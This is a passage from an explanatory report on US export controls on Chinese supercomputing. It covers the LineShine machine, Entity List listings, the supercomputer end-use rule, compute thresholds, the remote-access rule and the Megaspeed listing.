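LineShine also led on HPCG, with 22.00 petaflops against El Capitan's 17.41. It came only fourth on HPL-MxP, which allows the less precise arithmetic common in AI work. It reached 7.92 exaflops on that test and El Capitan reached 16.7, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California told Reuters that the machine would not make the top five if the big cloud companies entered their own systems.

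The Shenzhen center has not said who designed the LX2 or which factory made it. Tom's Hardware reports that one research firm attributes the design to Huawei, and Lockwood's notes list Huawei's mathematical library among the machine's software, but neither proves that Huawei designed the chip. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, is the obvious candidate for manufacturer, but only because the alternatives seem unavailable.

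The source of the fast memory is also unknown. Each processor uses eight stacks of it, so the Linpack run alone needed nearly 363,000 stacks. Lockwood says the researchers who use LineShine deliberately leave the memory's generation out of their papers. Without these details, outsiders cannot tell whether the entire machine could be rebuilt if foreign supplies stopped.

China's decision to publish surprised Addison Snell, head of the research firm Intersect360, more than the speed did. China may have published because a machine built from Chinese parts gives the United States less to cut off. Goodrich suspected that China also wanted to persuade people that export controls are useless.

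### Did the listings slow China?

US restrictions probably slowed Tianhe. NUDT had expected about 100 petaflops of peak performance in 2015 and got 95 about two years late. Some of that delay was not due to the United States. Intel did not formally launch Knights Landing, the processor NUDT had planned to use, until June 2016, so the 2015 target was doubtful anyway. NUDT also missed its own 2016 date for the Matrix-2000, the chip it developed as a replacement. The delay that the United States did cause came from the 2014 license requirement, which preceded the listing. The listing itself closed off other American parts and made a reversal less likely.

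China as a whole lost little time in those years, because TaihuLight took first place before Tianhe-2 was upgraded. The effect on the exascale machines is harder to judge. In 2017 Feldman gave China's target as 2019 or 2020. If the anonymous accounts of Linpack runs in 2021 are right, China was perhaps a year late, but still ahead of the American machine Frontier, which topped the list in 2022. Any delay could have had many causes, and nobody has published evidence that ties it to the 2019 listings.

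Energy use gives some idea of the effect of restricted access to foreign technology. LineShine uses about 42 percent more power than El Capitan and is about a fifth faster. A national computing center can afford the extra electricity. In low-precision arithmetic, however, LineShine is less than half as fast as El Capitan. Reuters attributes LineShine's lack of advanced AI chips to US controls on the tools for making them, which are separate from the listing of the Shenzhen center.

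Manufacturing volume may be a tighter limit than design. The Linpack run used 45,360 LX2 processors. Cozma reports that the chip has clusters of 40 cores with two switched off in each, a common way to salvage chips with small defects. China could make or obtain enough working processors for one large prestige project, but that doesn't establish how many chips the factory had to discard or whether it could supply ten such centers.

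Some American products have still reached the organizations despite the listings. Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) cites a June 2026 procurement notice in which the Jinan center awarded a Tianjin company a contract worth 148,500 yuan (about $22,000). The order listed Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics card and DGX Spark, a desktop AI computer.

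Nvidia openly sells the DGX Spark in China, though the Jinan center's listing still applies to it. The notice gives the quantity only as "one batch" and does not specify whether the cards were the standard version, which Nvidia cannot ship to China without a license, or a version made for the Chinese market. It records a contract award, not a delivery. At that price the center was buying equipment for a few desks, so the purchase suggests a gap in enforcement against sales through local dealers, but it is not evidence that supercomputers are being supplied this way.

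### Did they cause its self-sufficiency?

The Register predicted in 2015 that the Intel ban would push China to spend more on its own processors, and later events seem to support this. The Next Platform's *China Arms Upgraded Tianhe-2A Hybrid Supercomputer* (2017) attributes the Matrix-2000 to the halt in Xeon Phi shipments. Dongarra said that year that NUDT had taken about two years to design and install a replacement.

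The timing suggests that NUDT began work on the Matrix-2000 before the listing. A new high-performance processor takes years to develop; TaihuLight, for example, debuted five years after BlueLight was installed. Lu presented detailed specifications for the Matrix-2000 within months of the listing and less than a year after the Commerce Department's notice to Intel. He also said that NUDT had been working with signal processors for several years. The Next Platform concluded at the time that NUDT had already developed and tested the chip, and had probably made some. The two years that Dongarra described seem to be the time NUDT needed to turn an existing project into thousands of accelerators with usable software.

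China also had its own reasons to want domestic chips. The government was investing heavily in processors before the Intel decision became public, and The Register quoted an industry editor who said Chinese authorities disliked depending on foreign vendors because they feared hidden backdoors. Phytium was founded in August 2014, the same month the Commerce Department notified Intel, so the notice is very unlikely to have prompted its founding.

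The restrictions did change who bought the Chinese chips. Without them, NUDT would have installed Knights Landing, and the Matrix-2000 might have stayed a laboratory project or gone into a smaller machine. A guaranteed customer matters a great deal for a new processor, because programmers have little reason to adapt software to a chip nobody uses.

LineShine is the computer most likely to have resulted from the restrictions. Dongarra dates the start of its hardware development to 2023, two years after BIS listed the Shenzhen center and shortly after the broader controls of October 2022. *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026) presents it as an achievement without American graphics processors, with Chinese control of everything from chips to system software. The team still built on existing work. Its chief designer, Yutong Lu, had presented the Matrix-2000 in 2015, and the LX2 uses an instruction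 set from the British company Arm.

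## From named buyers to prohibited uses

Listing buyers by name left several gaps in the controls on Chinese supercomputing. NUDT kept buying for years under aliases, which BIS could add to the list only once it learned of them. A legally separate subsidiary could buy what its listed parent could not, and a new organization, such as a computing center, could buy freely until the committee noticed it and voted to list it. Chips from foreign factories, such as the processors TSMC made for Phytium, were often outside US jurisdiction.

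In October 2022 BIS addressed several of these gaps in one rule. The rule requires a license for many chips and computers if the exporter knows they are for a supercomputer in China, whoever the buyer is. It also extends US jurisdiction over foreign-made goods going to 28 organizations already on the list.

### Older controls on nuclear and military uses

BIS already had controls based on use when it listed NUDT in 2015, including Section 744.2, the nuclear provision it cited. Section 744.21, on military uses in China, dates from 2007, and BIS extended it to Chinese military users in 2020. For China it covers only certain products. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 744* reproduces the list, which begins with large shipments of depleted uranium. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control Policy* (2024) describes a separate provision that restricts microprocessors for military purposes.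 BIS's predecessor, the Bureau of Export Administration, was already revising the legal definition of "supercomputer" in *Computers* (1994).

The nuclear and military provisions apply only if the exporter knows that an export is connected to weapons or armed forces, which is hard for a sales office to find out. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) acknowledged a similar problem with its limits on Americans' work for foreign weapons programs. It said China's military-civil fusion made it harder to tell which products were for restricted uses.

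The 2022 rule is broader because it depends on a computer's speed instead of its purpose, so it covers even a weather service's computer if it is fast enough. A supplier can often learn that a customer is building a 150-petaflop machine without knowing what the machine will calculate.

### The October 2022 rule

The supercomputer control is in section 744.23. The current text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, covers every stage from a supercomputer's development and installation to its operation and repair. It also covers parts for equipment that will go into the machine. A replacement processor for an old supercomputer therefore needs a license, as a processor for a new one does.

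The section applies to chips, computers, electronic assemblies and components in specified classifications. Some of these classifications cover ordinary processors and servers that most Chinese buyers can get without a license. A center on the Entity List would need a license even for items outside these classifications, such as a desk lamp for its machine room.

In 2022 BIS set a presumption of denial for these applications, with an exception for certain users headquartered in the United States or in specified partner countries. The current text gives such users a presumption of approval unless they are majority-owned by a company from China or another restricted destination. BIS also reviews an application case by case if a foreign product outside the section's license requirement performs the same function. On its face, this review could help an American seller whose chip competes with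 a Chinese one.

BIS expected section 744.23 to add five license applications a year, compared with 1,600 from the new controls on advanced chips in the same rule. The estimate is a poor measure of lost sales because a company that expects a refusal has little reason to apply.

BIS rewrote the section a year later in its *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) and amended it in 2024 and January 2025. It now applies to supercomputers in China, Macau and every country under a US arms embargo.

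The other main change for supercomputing applies to organizations that BIS marks with "footnote 4" on the Entity List. BIS applies a broader version of the foreign direct product rule to goods going to one of these organizations if the seller knows that the organization is involved. BIS explained that many supercomputer parts based on US technology are made outside the United States, where conventional controls would not limit the American contribution.

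All sixteen supercomputing organizations are among the 28 that received the footnote, which took effect on October 21, 2022. The other twelve include AI and surveillance companies such as SenseTime and Megvii, and engineering universities such as the Harbin Institute of Technology. The footnote closed the route that the 2021 listing had left open to Phytium, since an advanced chip factory can hardly avoid using American equipment.

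BIS also explained its reasons in more detail than it had in 2021. It wrote that the types of computing facilities these organizations have are used to design stealth technology, space planes, hypersonic missiles and nuclear weapons. It still did not link any of those uses to a particular center.

When BIS explained the footnote, it announced no new license review policy for any of the sixteen entities. But Section 744.23 made licenses harder to get for the centers in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin, which had kept case-by-case review in 2019. A license application for a US-made processor for a supercomputer at one of these centers now faced a presumption of denial because of how the processor would be used, even if the center's own entry was more lenient.

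### What counts as a supercomputer

The Bureau of Industry and Security defines a supercomputer by its speed and size. The machine's theoretical capacity must be at least 100 petaflops in double precision, which uses 64-bit numbers, or 200 in single precision, which uses 32-bit numbers, and the machine must fit into 41,600 cubic feet. Double precision is standard in scientific simulation. Because the capacity is theoretical, a supplier can calculate it from the specifications without waiting for a Linpack benchmark result.

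The volume limit is large. In a note to the definition, BIS equates it to 6,400 square feet of floor with racks 6.5 feet high, which is enough room for 400 racks measuring four feet by four.

Nvidia's H100, an accelerator launched in 2022, has a peak double-precision speed of 67 teraflops in its fastest version when using its matrix units. Reaching 100,000 teraflops would therefore take 1,493 chips. The H100 is no faster in single precision, so reaching the single-precision threshold would take 2,986 chips, but meeting either threshold is enough. Even at four chips to a rack, a much lower density than in real AI clusters, 1,493 chips would need 374 racks and fit within the size limit.

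Tianhe-2A is very close to the rule's performance threshold. Feldman's 2017 figure for its peak was 95 petaflops, which would leave it just short. The June 2018 TOP500 entry lists 100.7, which would make it a supercomputer under the rule if its cabinets fit within the volume limit. A small change in processor clock speed could therefore decide whether a supplier of spare parts needed a license under section 744.23, although NUDT's listing would require one anyway.

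The definition covers large AI clusters because it does not depend on what the computer is for. But AI systems do much of their arithmetic with numbers of 16 bits or fewer, which the definition does not count. A company could design a chip that is fast at 8-bit arithmetic and slow at 32 and 64 bits, and a large cluster of such chips might stay under both thresholds. BIS has separate controls on advanced chips that take low-precision speed into account.

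It can also be unclear whether a room full of servers counts as one computer. The regulations define a "system" as items that "operate together to perform a function". Two thousand H100s training one AI model clearly qualify, but the same chips rented out separately to hundreds of customers might not. The exporter may not know how the buyer will connect them.

Smaller military computers are a more serious omission. Hypersonic simulations like those at the China Aerodynamics Research and Development Center may need far less than 100 petaflops. That center is on the Entity List, so a license requirement applies even if its computer is below that threshold.

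At the other extreme, LineShine's Linpack speed is about 22 times the double-precision threshold. But Section 744.23 can restrict only the components that are subject to the EAR, and a processor designed and made in China without the specified US technology is not subject to the EAR.

### One sale under each rule

Suppose a factory in Taiwan uses American equipment to make an ordinary server processor that meets the technical tests in the foreign direct product rules. The buyer is an unlisted Chinese company wholly owned by the listed Shenzhen center. It tells the factory that it will use the chips in its own new 150-petaflop computer in Shenzhen.

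| Rule | Does the factory need a US license? |
|---|---|
| Entity List, as in 2021 | No. The buyer is not listed, and the chip is outside US jurisdiction |
| Footnote 4 | Only if the factory knows that the listed center is involved, for example as the real user |
| Affiliates rule, if it were in force | Yes, because a listed organization owns at least half of the buyer |
| Section 744.23 | Yes, because the factory knows the chips are for a supercomputer in China |

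If the buyer says the chips are for office servers and the factory has no reason to doubt it, section 744.23 no longer applies, and only the affiliates rule would require a license. If the buyer instead belongs to a provincial weather bureau with no listed owner, section 744.23 is the only one of the four that could apply.

### What the seller has to know

Sellers can comply with a list of named buyers more easily than with a rule about prohibited uses. A clerk can check a name in seconds, and most false matches are easy to resolve. Under section 744.23, however, a company has to find out what its customer is building, and two careful companies could reach different conclusions about the same order.

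Under the export regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and a seller cannot escape the rule by deliberately avoiding the facts. But a chipmaker that sells through distributors may be honestly unaware of a dealer like the one in Tianjin that won the Jinan center's order for Nvidia equipment.

The same section requires a license for certain chipmaking equipment, materials, software and technology when the exporter knows they are for chip production at a Chinese factory but does not know whether the factory makes advanced chips. BIS has no equivalent rule for exporters who do not know whether a computer will reach 100 petaflops. Such a rule could bring much of the ordinary server trade with China under licensing, which may be why BIS has not adopted one.

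BIS can also tell a company directly that a particular sale needs a license. If it does so orally, it must follow up in writing within two working days. The Commerce Department's 2014 notice to Intel had much the same effect. A private notice does not warn the company's competitors, though, and a seller that has received no notice must still obey the general rule.

Better information would not have prevented every sale. Cadence admitted that it supplied NUDT even though it knew the university was behind the Central South name. For a seller like that, the size of the penalty and the chance of getting caught matter more than how BIS words the rule.

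### Subsidiaries and the affiliates rule

The affiliates rule of September 2025 would cover subsidiaries that BIS has not named while keeping some of the certainty that a list gives sellers. Sellers would still need ownership records, which can be hard to get for private Chinese companies, but they would not have to predict what a customer will do with a chip.

When the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the rule's one-year suspension by two months, to January 10, 2027, it did not consider the public comments on the original rule. It said it would consider them in later rulemaking.

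The affiliates rule applies at 50 percent ownership. If BIS's 2019 account of the shareholdings was right, the rule would have covered both Higon and Chengdu Haiguang Integrated Circuit as soon as BIS listed Sugon.

However, Hygon reported that Sugon held roughly a third of its shares, so the rule would not have covered Hygon through Sugon, and BIS would still have had to list Hygon by name. That listing would then have covered any company in which Hygon held at least half the shares. Chengdu Haiguang Microelectronics Technology might have needed its own entry too, because BIS described Hygon's share in it only as "substantial".

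All three are already on the list, so restoring the affiliates rule would not remove them. But the committee has more flexibility than an ownership test because it can decide that a one-third shareholder poses a significant risk. Under a fixed threshold, a listed owner might take a subsidiary out of the rule by selling a few shares.

### Computing power rented abroad

Section 744.23 covers supercomputers in China but not one in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents over the internet. BIS decided in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, and reaffirmed this in 2014, the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore use chips abroad that it could not import.

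BIS narrowed that gap on November 19, 2026, when *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) added section 744.24(a)(1). The section requires a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere if the exporter knows the center will provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is Chinese, and those from Macau and other arms-embargoed countries. BIS reviews applications case by case and exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

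The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. For a typical AI chip, this measure is the number of trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a score of roughly 15,800, so about 760 H100s reach the threshold. That is roughly half the number needed for a supercomputer under the other definition.

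Unlike the supercomputer definition, the new measure counts the low-precision arithmetic that AI systems use and adds together data centers that work as a linked whole. A Chinese customer therefore cannot get around the threshold by spreading one large job across several connected buildings.

The license requirement also applies to later changes in use. A data center that bought its chips for local customers needs a license if it later wants to rent more than the threshold amount to a Chinese company. Data centers that were already doing so have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain one. BIS is taking comments on the rule until January 19. Morrison Foerster considers the rule's statements about the legal status of earlier data center arrangements open to challenge.

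### New listings since 2022

BIS continued to list organizations by name after it introduced controls on supercomputer use. In March 2025 it added Suma Technology and the server maker Nettrix, among others, citing their role in developing exascale supercomputers and their manufacturing for Sugon. It also added several subsidiaries of Inspur, two years after listing the parent group. The affiliates rule, which BIS issued six months later, would have covered any subsidiary in which the parent held at least half the shares.

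The Megaspeed listing of November 2026 was also slow. The Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024, and Nvidia put it on a "no sell" list in June 2025, according to a government statement that Bot Mutiny describes. BIS listed Megaspeed 17 months later. The six companies listed with it include Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary, according to ChinaTechNews' *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). Because the affiliates rule was suspended, BIS had to name each company it wanted to restrict.

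As with Sugon's chip suppliers in 2019, BIS relied on a "significant risk" and did not say that any chips had been diverted. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. Reuters identified Alibaba as the owner of Apex Enterprise Solutions, another of the seven. Alibaba said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would pursue legal remedies.

The remote-access rule had already required a license for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, where all seven companies are based, unless the buyer was US-owned. The listing extends that requirement to everything subject to the EAR and adds a presumption of denial. Suppliers will also find it much harder to claim that they knew of no reason to refuse an order from Megaspeed.
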